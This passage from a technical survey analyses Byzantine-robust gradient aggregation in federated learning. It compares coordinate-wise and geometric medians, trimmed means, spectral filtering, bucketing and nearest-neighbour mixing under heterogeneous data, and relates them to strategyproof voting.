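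If the honest values are symmetric and concentrated around a single centre, a median does much better. Normal errors are the standard example.

### One coordinate with normal errors

Suppose, for simplicity, that the true gradient is 0, and that 900 honest participants each send it plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Another 100 participants are hostile and all send a large positive number.

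The median has 500 values on either side. All the hostile values are above it, so 500 of the 900 honest ones are below it. That puts the median at about the 55.6th percentile of the honest distribution, which is 0.14.

In one dimension, no rule can guarantee a smaller error than the median's, even with unlimited data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why some error must remain. If two normal distributions have centres a small distance apart, the attacker can add hostile values to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and the server can't tell which centre is the true one. With 10% hostile values, this works for centres up to 0.28 apart, so any rule is off by at least 0.14 for one of them.

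### A million coordinates

Now suppose each update has d = 1,000,000 coordinates, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1 in each, written N(0, I_d). As before, a typical honest update lies about √d = 1,000 from the true gradient. The mean of the 900 honest updates is much closer, at about 1,000/√900 ≈ 33.

The hostile participants can push the coordinate-wise median by 0.14 in every coordinate at once. The total shift is

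0.14 × √1,000,000 = 140

which is more than four times the sampling error of the honest mean. Each coordinate is as accurate as it can be, but the small errors all have the same sign and add up.

The geometric median does slightly better. Suppose the hostile participants all send the same vector, and let t be how far the result moves towards it. Each hostile update pulls with a force of 1, for a total of 100. The honest updates lie about 1,000 from the centre in all sorts of directions, nearly all of them almost perpendicular to the shift. From the shifted point, they are therefore about √(1,000² + t²) away. Most of their pulls cancel, but each one pulls back towards the centre with an average force of t/√(1,000² + t²). The forces balance when

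900 × t/√(1,000² + t²) = 100

which gives t ≈ 112. For a general hostile share δ, the same calculation gives a shift of δ√d/√(1 − 2δ).

Diakonikolas and Kane report that both medians can have errors of order δ√d. Diakonikolas and colleagues credit Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) with the proof for the geometric median. The table gives the shifts for a million coordinates when the hostile vectors lie far out.

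| Hostile share | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 140 | 112 |
| 30% | 566 | 474 |
| 45% | 1,335 | 1,423 |

When 1% of about 1,000 participants are hostile, the shift is smaller than the sampling error, so the attack has little effect in a single round. Adding participants reduces the sampling error but not the shift. With 90,000 honest participants and 10,000 hostile ones, the honest mean is about 3.3 from the true gradient, but the medians still move by 140 and 112. Kamath (2025) makes the same point about the limit of infinite data in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*.

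### An attack with vectors of normal length

The attack works even with vectors of ordinary length. A vector of a million ones has a length of 1,000, the same as a typical honest update. If all 100 hostile participants send it, their values exceed 0.14 in every coordinate and they pull the geometric median with their full force, so both medians move as far as they would for much longer vectors.

The plain average moves by 100 in this attack, less than either median. When colluders keep their vectors to a normal length, the medians protect no better than averaging does.

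The shift is easiest to see along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates increase equally. Honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in this direction, so nearly all of them lie within 4 of the centre. The coordinate-wise median lies 140 from the centre in this direction, even though it is well inside the honest range in every coordinate.

Whether a shift of 112 is harmful depends on the length of the true gradient. If the gradient has a length of 1,000, the step is still mostly right. If it has a length of 100, the hostile participants can push the geometric median past zero, so the model takes a small step uphill. The danger is greater late in training, when the gradients are small.

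The trimmed mean does worse than either median here, even though it has the best κ. If the hostile values lie above all the honest ones, the server discards the 100 hostile values and the lowest 100 honest ones in each coordinate. The remaining honest values average 0.21, so the total shift is about 213. This result fits Diakonikolas and Kane's error rates in one dimension. The median's error is of order δ under normal errors, and the trimmed mean's is of order δ√log(1/δ) when the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Because κ measures a rule's worst case over all possible honest updates, a rule with a worse κ can still be the better choice for ordinary noise.

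### What "dimension-free" means

These results seem to contradict the coefficients given earlier, which don't depend on d. Allouah and colleagues say their analysis removes the dependence on dimension for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and their bound for the geometric median doesn't contain d either.

Both results are correct because they measure the error relative to different quantities. The coefficient κ is relative to the honest variance V, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. For N(0, I_d), V is about d, so √V grows as √d. With a million coordinates, √V is about 1,000. If 10% of participants are hostile, the geometric median's coefficient is about 5.06 and the bound on its error is √5.06 × 1,000 ≈ 2,250, well above the actual shift of 112. With 100 coordinates, a typical honest update lies 10 from the centre and the median moves by about 1.1. In both cases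 the shift is about 11% of √V.

Minsker's lemma works the same way, because its radius r has to be about 1,000 here to cover most of the honest updates.

When Kamath, or Diakonikolas and Kane, call an error independent of the dimension, they mean the part due to hostile inputs, measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate. For the geometric median, that part grows from about 1.1 standard deviations with 100 coordinates to about 112 with a million, so it is not independent of the dimension in this sense. Calling a rule "dimension-free" therefore means little without stating the unit of error.

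Removing d from the coefficient was still real progress. Farhadkhani and colleagues had bounded the error by a multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. For the coordinate-wise median, their multiple was

(n/(2(n − f))) × min(2√(n − f), √d)

With 900 honest and 100 hostile participants and a million coordinates, the old bound is about 33. The later analysis reduces it to about 1.6. The new bound shows that the median doesn't get worse relative to the honest spread as the group or the model grows, contrary to what the old bound suggested.

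The error scales with the honest spread, so reducing the spread reduces the error. Farhadkhani and colleagues do this with momentum, where each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If the new gradient gets a weight of 0.1 and the old average a weight of 0.9, independent errors eventually shrink to about 23% of their original size. In the example, the geometric median's shift would fall from 112 to about 26. But a running average includes old gradients, so it lags behind the true gradient as the model changes.

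### Rules that avoid the √d factor

The Tukey median addresses the problem in the diagonal example by checking every direction instead of only the axes. Any flat boundary through a candidate point divides the inputs into two sides, with inputs on the boundary counted on both. The candidate's depth is the smallest share of inputs on one side of any such boundary, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. A point at 140 on the diagonal would have almost no honest updates beyond it, so its depth would be low.

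For normal errors, Kamath gives the Tukey median's error as order √(d/n) + δ. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the second doesn't grow with d. But finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, and the running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method with the same accuracy that combines one-dimensional medians from many directions. The number of directions grows roughly like 2ᵈ, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 coordinates.

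Until 2016, according to Kamath, every known method either took exponential time or had an error that grew with a power of d. Diakonikolas and colleagues then found a way around this dilemma with spectral filters, the method mentioned earlier that looks for a direction in which the updates are unusually spread out. The server repeats these steps:

1. Compute the average of the updates and find the direction in which their variance is largest.
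2. If that variance is about what honest updates would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each update lies from the average in that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are far more updates than a normal distribution would allow, and remove them.

In the attack with a million ones, the hostile updates raise the variance along the diagonal from 1 to about 90,000. With only 900 honest updates in a million dimensions, chance produces a direction with a variance of about 1,200, but the hostile direction still stands out. The filter may remove some honest updates, and it doesn't have to catch every hostile one. Hostile updates that point in random directions are hard to detect, but they mostly cancel in the average.

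For normal errors, the filter's error is of order √(d/n) + δ√log(1/δ), and its running time is polynomial in n and d. With 1,000 participants and a million coordinates, ignoring constant factors, the sampling term √(d/n) is about 32 and the hostile term is about 0.15. Nearly all of the error is sampling error, which no rule can remove. Reducing it to the size of the hostile term takes at least on the order of d/δ² updates, or about 100 million in this example.

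The medians still take much less computation. Allouah and colleagues put the computation for the coordinate-wise median at order dn, and they point out that the computation for spectral methods doesn't stay proportional to d. A full table of the variances and covariances of a million coordinates would have 10¹² entries, although Diakonikolas and colleagues need only approximate the largest variance.

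The filter also depends on knowing how much honest updates normally vary. With only an upper limit on their variance in each direction, the error from hostile updates rises to order √δ. With 10% hostile participants, that is about 0.32 standard deviations, still tiny compared with a shift of 112.

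## Do medians protect training when honest participants hold different data?

The spread of the honest updates determines how far attackers can move a median. If everyone draws from the same data, that spread is only noise. But participants with different data send different updates even if each computes its gradient exactly, so more computation doesn't remove the spread.

### A median can fail with nobody hostile

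Suppose eleven honest participants train a model with one parameter, x. Six of them have the loss ½(x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1. The other five have the loss ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. At x = 0, the six send a gradient of +1 and the five send −1. The mean is 1/11, so averaging moves x slightly to the left. The median is +1, the same as it would be if the other five did not participate.

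The same thing happens in every round. With averaging, training ends at x = −0.09, where the average loss over all eleven is about 0.50. With the median, x keeps moving until it reaches −1, where the six have no loss, the five have a loss of 2 each, and the average loss is 0.91. The median has stayed within the honest range, so its guarantees all hold. The geometric median gives the same result because there is only one coordinate. A larger group with the same proportions would not help.

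This kind of failure can happen without two clusters. Karimireddy and colleagues' paper on centred clipping gives a skewed, single-peaked distribution of honest values with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Adding participants does not close the gap between the mean and the median.

They also tested medians on handwritten digits, with 16 honest participants and a data set in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Each participant had a random share of the same data, but computed each gradient from a single image, so most gradients came from images of the two most common digits. The median rules reached only 75% accuracy, the same as those two digits' share of the data. Participants can fix this by using larger batches, because a gradient computed from many images reflects all the digits.

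Larger batches no longer help if each participant holds only some of the digits. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi tested this with 20 honest participants in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). They again made some digits much rarer than others, then compared dividing the images randomly with dividing them by digit. In a separate test with equally common digits, 5 of 25 participants were hostile and copied an honest one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

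| Rule | Nobody hostile, similar data | Nobody hostile, different data | Copying, similar data | Copying, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

When no participant was hostile, dividing the images by digit lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points with the coordinate-wise median and by almost nothing with averaging. An accuracy of 80% also overstates how well the models did, because they had learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping stayed close to averaging throughout, but it used a large threshold and may have clipped very little.

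### Hostile updates that look honest

The copying attack needs no unusual vectors. Suppose two hostile participants join the group of eleven and copy one of the five who send −1. With seven values of −1 and six of +1, the median changes from +1 to −1, while the average moves only from 0.09 to −0.08. The copies are identical to an honest update, so no test of a single round's vectors can exclude them, including a limit on distant inputs.

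Averaging limits the damage here because each copy adds only one participant's weight. In the experiment with 25 participants, the copied participant and its five copies together had 24% of the total weight, and every other honest participant still had 4%. When the honest updates form groups of similar size, a few extra copies can decide which group a median follows, so their effect can be out of proportion to their number.

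Hostile participants can also make up a vector that lies well within the honest spread. The "a little is enough" attack does this by moving a modest number of standard deviations from the honest mean in every coordinate. These small shifts can add up to a large distance, as the example with a million coordinates showed. When honest data are more varied, the attack can make larger shifts that still look ordinary.

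Small biases also add up over rounds. Suppose each round's result has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant bias of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the random errors typically add up to about 10, because they partly cancel, and the bias also adds up to 10. After 10,000 rounds, the random errors typically total about 100, while the bias totals 1,000.

In practice, the gradient of the loss limits this drift. If the loss is ½μx², its gradient is μx, and a constant bias b in the gradient makes training stop at x = −b/μ instead of x = 0. The loss there is b²/(2μ), so the same bias does more damage when the loss is flatter (smaller μ).

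Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this leaves a lasting error for any rule that ignores who sent which update in earlier rounds, including both medians, the trimmed mean and Krum. In a large enough group, there are training problems where the expected loss remains above its minimum by at least the order of δσ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of an honest participant's gradient. This holds even if everyone draws from the same data. A rule can therefore limit the error in every round and still fail to train a good model.

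### Averaging each participant over time

Noise changes from round to round, while a useful attack has to keep pushing the same way. A server can exploit this difference through momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its gradients, so the server doesn't have to store anything. The weight of 0.9 used earlier for the old average shrinks independent errors to about 23% of their original size, and a weight of 0.99 shrinks them to about 7%. A constant bias doesn't shrink. With a weight of 0.9, a hostile vector that was one standard deviation from the honest mean is therefore more than four standard deviations away. The attacker has to reduce the bias to stay hidden, which also reduces the damage.

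Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with similar data and a suitable aggregation rule, momentum lets the gradient shrink towards zero as training goes on, even against attacks coordinated over many rounds. The proof assumes that the hostile participants stay the same throughout. If a different set could be hostile in each round, every method would have the lasting error. They suggest registering participants in advance, which would also make it harder for one attacker to pose as several.

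Momentum doesn't change the tolerated share of hostile participants, and it doesn't reduce the differences between updates that come from different data. It averages a participant's gradients with that participant's own earlier ones, so someone who only has Welsh text still sends an update based only on Welsh text. Suppose noise and differences in data each contribute a standard deviation of 1, for a total of about 1.41. Momentum with a weight of 0.9 removes most of the noise, but the total only falls to about 1.03.

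### Averaging random groups first

Bucketing mixes the updates of different participants. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups ("buckets") of at most s, and averages each group. It then takes the median of the group averages.

Splitting the group of eleven into pairs gives five buckets of two updates and one bucket with a single update. A pair with one +1 and one −1 averages 0. Across all possible shuffles, the median of the six bucket averages is 0 about 87% of the time and 0.5 otherwise. It averages about 0.065, close to the true mean of 0.09, whereas the plain median is always 1.

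Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing, with s participants per bucket, divides the expected squared distance between two honest inputs by s. But one hostile member can set a bucket's average to anything, so the hostile share of the inputs can rise by a factor of s, and the tolerated share of hostile participants falls from one half to about 1/(2s). With 5 hostile participants out of 25, buckets of two give 13 inputs, of which at most 5 are hostile, and a median can handle that. Buckets of three give 9 inputs, and the attackers can control a majority of 5.

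The fewer hostile participants there are, the larger the buckets can be. With suitably sized buckets, the geometric median's expected squared error is proportional to the hostile share, so it is zero when nobody is hostile. The plain medians lack this property. When nobody is hostile, the server can put everyone in one bucket, which is ordinary averaging.

Grouping updates in pairs was enough to improve accuracy greatly in the digit experiments. With different data and no hostile participants, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.3% with the geometric median and from 80.4% to 95.6% with the coordinate-wise median. Under the copying attack, accuracy with the geometric median rose from 78.9% to 91.2%, almost as good as averaging, but the coordinate-wise median reached only 78.6% and Krum 53.2%.

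The main objection to bucketing is that it depends on luck. A shuffle can put similar updates in the same bucket, which leaves the bucket averages as far apart as the original updates. Allouah and colleagues point out that no bucket size can guarantee a smaller spread in every round, even when every participant is honest, and that the unlucky rounds give an attacker the best opportunities.

### Averaging nearest neighbours first

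Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not depend on chance. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies the median.

In the group of eleven with f = 1, each update becomes the average of the ten updates nearest to it, including itself. For a participant who sent +1, those are all six values of +1 and four values of −1, which average 0.2. For a participant who sent −1, they are five values of −1 and five of +1, which average 0. The gap between the two camps shrinks from 2 to 0.2. The median is now 0.2, so its distance from the true mean falls from 0.91 to 0.11.

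As with Krum, a hostile vector can enter an honest participant's average only if some honest update is at least as far from that participant's update, so very distant vectors have no effect on that average. Mixing works with any hostile minority, but the server needs a value for f and has to compare every pair of updates.

If the original rule has a robustness coefficient κ, the coefficient with mixing is at most

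(8f/(n − f)) × (κ + 1)

For the geometric median with one hostile participant in 100, this lowers the bound from about 4.1 to 0.41. But the formula improves on the plain median's bound only when fewer than about 9% of participants are hostile. With 4 hostile participants out of 17, the formula gives a bound of 23, compared with 8.3 for the plain median.

Experiments with that same mix of 4 hostile and 13 honest participants went much better than the bound implies. The honest participants held very different mixtures of digits, and all of them used momentum. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives each rule's accuracy in per cent under whichever of five attacks lowered it most.

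| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Mixing gave every rule by far its best worst-case result, although it wasn't best in every comparison. Against the "a little is enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92% on its own, 81% with mixing and 40% with bucketing. Bucketing had little margin in this test because seventeen participants in pairs make nine buckets, and the attackers can control four of them. Even with mixing, the worst attacks left results about 20 percentage points below honest averaging.

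### The error that remains

No remedy can remove the error, because the server can't tell a hostile update from an honest one computed from rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error. Let ζ² be the largest average squared distance between the honest participants' true gradients and their mean. For any training method, no matter how many rounds or how much computation it uses, there are honest losses for which the expected squared length of the final gradient is at least of order δζ².

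Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, give an upper bound for a method that combines momentum with a robust rule. The server also rescales the aggregated vector to a fixed length before each step, so hostile participants can change the direction of a step but not its size. After K rounds, the smallest expected gradient length reached so far is at most

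4κζ + a term of order 1/K^(1/4)

Ten thousand times as many rounds make the second term ten times smaller and leave the first unchanged.

The first term arises because, with steps of fixed length, the proof can guarantee progress only while the true gradient is more than twice as long as the error in the aggregated vector. After long training with small steps, momentum has removed the noise, and the honest vectors differ only because of their data. The average distance between two of them is then at most 2ζ. The error is at most κ times this distance, or 2κζ, and doubling that gives 4κζ.

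With 3 hostile participants out of 20, the geometric median's unsquared coefficient κ is 2.43, which makes the remaining term about 9.7ζ. With no hostile participants, κ is 2 and the term is still 8ζ. These bounds are loose, but some of the error is real. In the group of eleven, the median stops at x = −1, where the honest mean gradient still has length 0.91 and ζ is about 1.

In the experiments, 3 of 20 participants were hostile, the honest ones held digits sorted by label, and every method used nearest-neighbour mixing. When the hostile participants reversed their gradients, the new method reached about 86% accuracy, compared with 82% for ordinary momentum with shrinking steps and 77 to 79% with constant steps. Under two other attacks, all three methods performed similarly, at 88 to 96%. Bolatov and colleagues also trained a very small language model, with 0.4 million parameters, on different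 passages of Shakespeare. Its perplexity, roughly the number of plausible options for the next character, fell from over 60 to between 10 and 11 under each of three attacks. These results show that training can still work well when honest participants hold different data and some participants are hostile. They don't show how large the remaining error was, because the experiments had no attack-free run for comparison.

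The remaining error can vanish if a single model can fit everyone's data. Every honest gradient is then zero at the best model, so honest updates become more alike as training approaches that model, and a hostile update becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error vanishes when the differences between honest gradients are small enough relative to the mean honest gradient. They expect that large neural networks often meet this condition, because they have enough parameters to fit very varied data.

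A plain median can fail to find a model that suits everyone, even when one exists. Suppose the eleven participants train a model with two parameters, where the first matters only to the six and the second only to the five. One model can suit them all, but in each round the six send 0 for the second parameter, so its median update is 0 and it never changes. The geometric median also fails, because when six of eleven vectors are identical, it always equals that vector. Something similar probably happened with the rare digits, since one network could learn all of them when trained with averaging.

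### Ten clients with one hostile among them

Without a central server, participants have to agree on a result among themselves, and a hostile one can interfere with the agreement. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) compared methods based on the mean with methods based on the geometric median in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*. Ten clients trained a model on handwritten digits, and one reversed its gradients.

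One mean-based method averaged only the most tightly packed group of updates. The other computed the means of many subsets, discarded extreme values in each coordinate, and took the midpoint of the remaining range. The median-based versions did the same with geometric medians instead of means.

With a server and similar or mildly different data, all four methods exceeded 91%, so the choice of method made little difference. Without a server, the clients exchanged vectors over several rounds of agreement before each training step. On mildly different data, both mean-based methods failed to converge, while the median-based ones reached 77.8% and 78.8%. With two hostile clients, the median-based methods fell to 65% and 62%, and the mean-based methods failed again.

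The clients' data differed very little in these tests. For each digit, eight of the ten clients had a tenth of the images, one had 5% and one had 15%. When each client had images of at most two digits, both kinds of method failed without a server. The median therefore did better when the honest updates were fairly similar, and under only one kind of attack.

### Who loses accuracy when a few hospitals train together

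Most experiments create differences between participants artificially, by dividing up a standard data set. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used medical data that was already divided: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions, and images of skin lesions from six centres. The study included 54,214 training runs. The table shows results when no institution is hostile and all have equal weight, first overall and then for the worst-served institution.

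| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 / 69.8 | 79.2 / 65.6 | 44.3 / 37.1 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8 | 79.7 / 64.4 | 44.2 / 37.8 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7 | 81.9 / 64.3 | 49.4 / 43.5 |

The heart disease figures are ordinary accuracy in per cent. The breast cancer figures measure how often the model correctly predicts which of two patients survives longer. The skin lesion figures average the accuracy for each lesion type, so rare types count as much as common ones.

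The medians scored more than five points lower than averaging on skin lesions and two to three points lower on breast cancer. On heart disease, the coordinate-wise median beat averaging, even for the worst-served hospital, so a median isn't always worse when participants hold different data. Centred clipping lost almost no points on any of the three tasks.

Malkani found that an institution's influence depended mainly on how far its updates were from the others, rather than on its size. In the heart disease data, the outlier was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 patients, and the coordinate-wise median gave it about half of an equal share of influence. In the skin lesion data, the outlier was the largest centre, with 53% of the images, and the medians gave it less than half of an equal share. The smallest centre gained influence there, and its local accuracy rose from 76.6% with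 averaging to 91.3% with the geometric median.

One hostile hospital that stayed within the spread of honest updates could do a lot of harm with either median, but little with averaging. On the heart disease data, an attacker sent a vector one standard deviation from the honest mean in every coordinate. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points with averaging, 9.5 with the coordinate-wise median, and 8.6 with the geometric median.

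This is easier in a small group, because neighbouring values are far apart. Suppose three honest hospitals send −1, 0 and 1, and a hostile one sends −0.82, which is one standard deviation below the honest mean. The average moves to about −0.2, while the median moves to −0.41, twice as far from the honest mean.

Across all the attacks on the heart disease task, the coordinate-wise median ended at 64.4% and averaging at 64.3%. The median helped more on the other two tasks. For instance, when the largest breast cancer region was hostile, the attack lowered the score by 18.8 points with averaging and by 3.6 with the coordinate-wise median.

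These figures separate the damage done by an attack from the loss of the hostile hospital's honest data. For each attack, Malkani repeated the training without that hospital and gave the others exactly the same batches as before. When Cleveland, the largest heart disease hospital, was hostile, the attack itself did no measurable damage under the coordinate-wise median. But the median lost 19.1 points from the absence of Cleveland's honest data, compared with 8.2 for averaging, so its total loss was larger (18.8 points against 15.4).

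The usual remedies don't suit such small groups. Pairing four hospitals gives only two buckets, and one hostile hospital controls one of them. With six hospitals, two hostile ones can control two of the three buckets.

Weighting hospitals by their number of patients raised overall accuracy on all three tasks with averaging, but it can do serious harm with a median. Because the largest skin lesion centre holds more than half of the images, the weighted coordinate-wise median is always exactly that centre's update. Even when no centre was hostile, accuracy at the second-largest centre fell to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. When the largest centre was hostile, the model performed close to random guessing. The other five centres lost less than one percentage point of accuracy by leaving the group, because their data had no effect on the model.

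## Does a median remove the reward for exaggerating?

The hostile participants so far have wanted to wreck the model, but a hospital that only wants the shared model to suit its own patients may also gain by sending something other than its true update. El-Mhamdi and colleagues study groups in which every participant, called a voter, behaves this way and wants the result to be near their own target. When the vote is on a single number, a median removes the reward for lying. With more numbers, the coordinate-wise median still removes it for anyone acting alone, but the geometric median does not.

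### Exaggeration under the mean

Suppose five people vote on the temperature of a shared office, and they want 18, 19, 21, 22 and 25 degrees. If they all vote honestly, the mean is 21. But if the person who wants 25 knows that the other four votes add up to 80, they can vote 45, which makes the total 125 and the mean 25. This is the earlier attack on linear rules, used here by someone who just wants a warmer office.

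The others can do the same, so the votes escalate until they reach the limits the rule sets. With votes limited to between 10 and 30, this ends when the people who want 18 and 19 vote 10, those who want 22 and 25 vote 30, and the fifth votes 25. The mean is then 21 and nobody can do better by changing only their own vote, but nobody has voted honestly. The choice of limits also affects the result, since the mean would be 22 with limits of 10 and 60.

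The same incentive exists in federated learning, even if participants only want accuracy on their own data. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four participants whose losses, apart from constants, are x², (x − 0.5)², (x − 1)² and 3(x − 2)². If all four send honest gradients, training with averaged gradients ends at x = 1.25. If the first participant triples its gradient, training ends at x = 0.94. Its loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the fourth participant's loss rises from 1.69 to 3.39.

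### Voting on a single number

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer to their target by misreporting it, whatever the others report. The median of an odd number of votes has this property. In the office, the median is 21. The person who wants 25 can't raise it, because any vote above 21 has the same effect as 25, and a vote below 21 could only lower it. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) make the general argument in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* that a voter can move the median only by voting on the opposite side of it from their target, which moves it further away.

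Colluding doesn't help either. Colluders can raise the median only if at least one of them whose target is at or below the median votes above it, and that person ends up worse off.

The argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that when voters with such preferences report only their favourites, the strategyproof rules that are efficient and treat voters alike are exactly those that take the median of the votes and some fixed extra ballots, with fewer extra ballots than voters.

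For example, adding four fixed ballots of 10 to the five office votes makes the median 18, the lowest real vote. Choosing the lowest vote is therefore strategyproof, but that doesn't make it robust, because without a lower limit on votes one hostile person could lower the result as far as they liked.

### The midpoint problem

With an even number of votes, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the middle two, which restores the reward for exaggerating. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the simplest case. Two voters want 0 and 1, and if both vote honestly, the midpoint is 0.5. If the first votes −1 instead, the midpoint is 0, which is what that voter wanted.

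This also affects the four participants in the training example. With honest gradients, the median rule ends at x = 0.75. Tripling the first participant's gradient now changes nothing, because it was already the highest. But the participant who wants 0.5 can send a huge positive gradient in every round. The middle two gradients then come from the participants who want 0 and 1, and training stops at exactly 0.5.

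Adding one of Moulin's fixed ballots solves the problem by making the number of votes odd. Alternatively, the server could always take the lower of the two middle values.

### Strategyproof rules in many dimensions

The coordinate-wise median of an odd number of votes is strategyproof too. In each coordinate, a lie either leaves the median where it is or moves it further from the voter's target, so the overall distance can't shrink.

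However, voters who collude can all gain. In the earlier example, three voters want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is 1 away from each target. If all three report (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the median moves to that point, which is about 0.82 away from each target.

*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* proves that there are few alternatives. If a strategyproof rule treats voters alike, returns the shared target when everyone agrees, moves with its inputs and limits each voter's influence, it must pick a fixed rank in each coordinate, such as the middle value or the second lowest, along one set of perpendicular axes. With three or more voters, the geometric median meets all the other conditions but doesn't work coordinate by coordinate, so it can't be strategyproof. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility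 location* (2020) summarises a similar result for the plane, which Kim and Roush proved in 1984.

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof, but the sum of its distances to the targets can be up to about 1.55 times the smallest possible sum, which the geometric median achieves. No strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for every group size and number of coordinates.

### A lie that moves the geometric median

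El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the geometric median's failure with three voters, each of whom pulls the median toward their reported point with unit force. The first voter is at (0, 0), the second is so far to the right that their pull is always horizontal, and the third wants (0, 2). The three pulls cancel only if they point 120 degrees apart, so for the reports considered here, the median lies on a line rising from (0, 0) at 60 degrees to the horizontal.

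If the third voter honestly reports (0, 2), the median is (0.577, 1), at a distance of 1.155 from the target. If the voter exaggerates and reports (0, 3), the median is (0.866, 1.5), at a distance of 1. The honest distance is about 1.15 times as large, and no lie can gain more than this here.

The voter pulls with a force of one in both cases, but the lie changes the direction of the pull. It points more upwards and less to the left, because a leftward pull would mostly work against the distant second voter.

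An input can offset a pull of up to one, so a voter who reports a point can move the median there if the others' combined pull at that point is at most one. The voter can't move the median anywhere else. The best lie is therefore to report the reachable point nearest the target, which here is (0.866, 1.5). If the target is reachable, the voter gets it by reporting it honestly.

### Why no fixed factor limits the gain

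Now suppose that 10,000 other voters are split equally among the corners of a long, thin rectangle, at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Without the last voter, the geometric median is at the centre. Moving horizontally from the centre hardly changes the directions of the corners' pulls, so they still nearly cancel and the net pull back is weak. Moving vertically changes the directions much more, so the pull back is stronger. The last voter can therefore shift the result by about 0.1 horizontally but only about 0.001 vertically, and the reachable points form a very flat ellipse.

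An honest voter pulls straight towards the target, but because the group resists more in one direction than the other, the result usually isn't the reachable point nearest the target. For the worst-placed targets, the honest result is about five times as far away as that point. For a rectangle with corners at (±X, ±1), the largest factor approaches

(1 + X²) / (2X)

as the group grows. This is about 5 for X = 10 and 50 for X = 100. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a rectangle of this kind to prove that no fixed factor limits the gain for every set of votes.

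The gain is large only as a proportion, though. With 10,000 voters, the target in the proof is about a millionth of a unit from the honest result, and lying cuts this distance to about a fifth of a millionth. If the target is 0.1 away in the same direction, lying reduces the distance by about 0.5%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that large gains require very precisely placed targets, so strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice.

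### Many voters from one distribution

A limit does exist if the other votes are independent draws from one smooth distribution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this for at least five dimensions. With enough voters, the reachable points almost certainly form something close to an ellipsoid, and its shape depends on how strongly the group resists movement in each direction. Let Λ be the strongest resistance divided by the weakest. In the limit, the honest result is at most

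(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

times as far from the target as the best result a lie can achieve. El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive this expression for two dimensions, and Kantorovich's inequality extends it to any number. If the group resists equally in all directions, the factor is 1 and the reward for lying disappears. It is 1.25 for Λ = 4 and about 5 for Λ = 100, the ratio in the thin rectangle.

They also simulated half a million votes from a two-dimensional normal distribution, with 5,000 colluders who shared a target. The colluders gained more as the distribution became more stretched.

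In the rectangle, a voter's best lie is to report a point closer to the long axis than their true target. The voter loses a little on the dimension where people mostly agree but gains more on the polarised one. If everyone did this and the vertical spread of the votes halved, the largest factor for the next voter would rise from about 5 to about 10. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could become a vicious cycle in which voters ignore everything except the most polarised dimension, but they don't prove that it would.

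The incentive is stronger for voters who care most about the polarised dimension. If a voter in the rectangle example cares three times as much about horizontal distance as vertical distance, the largest factor rises to about 15.

### The skewed geometric median

To reduce this incentive, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose the skewed geometric median. The server stretches or shrinks the space, takes the geometric median, and reverses the change. Shrinking the polarised axis weakens pulls along it.

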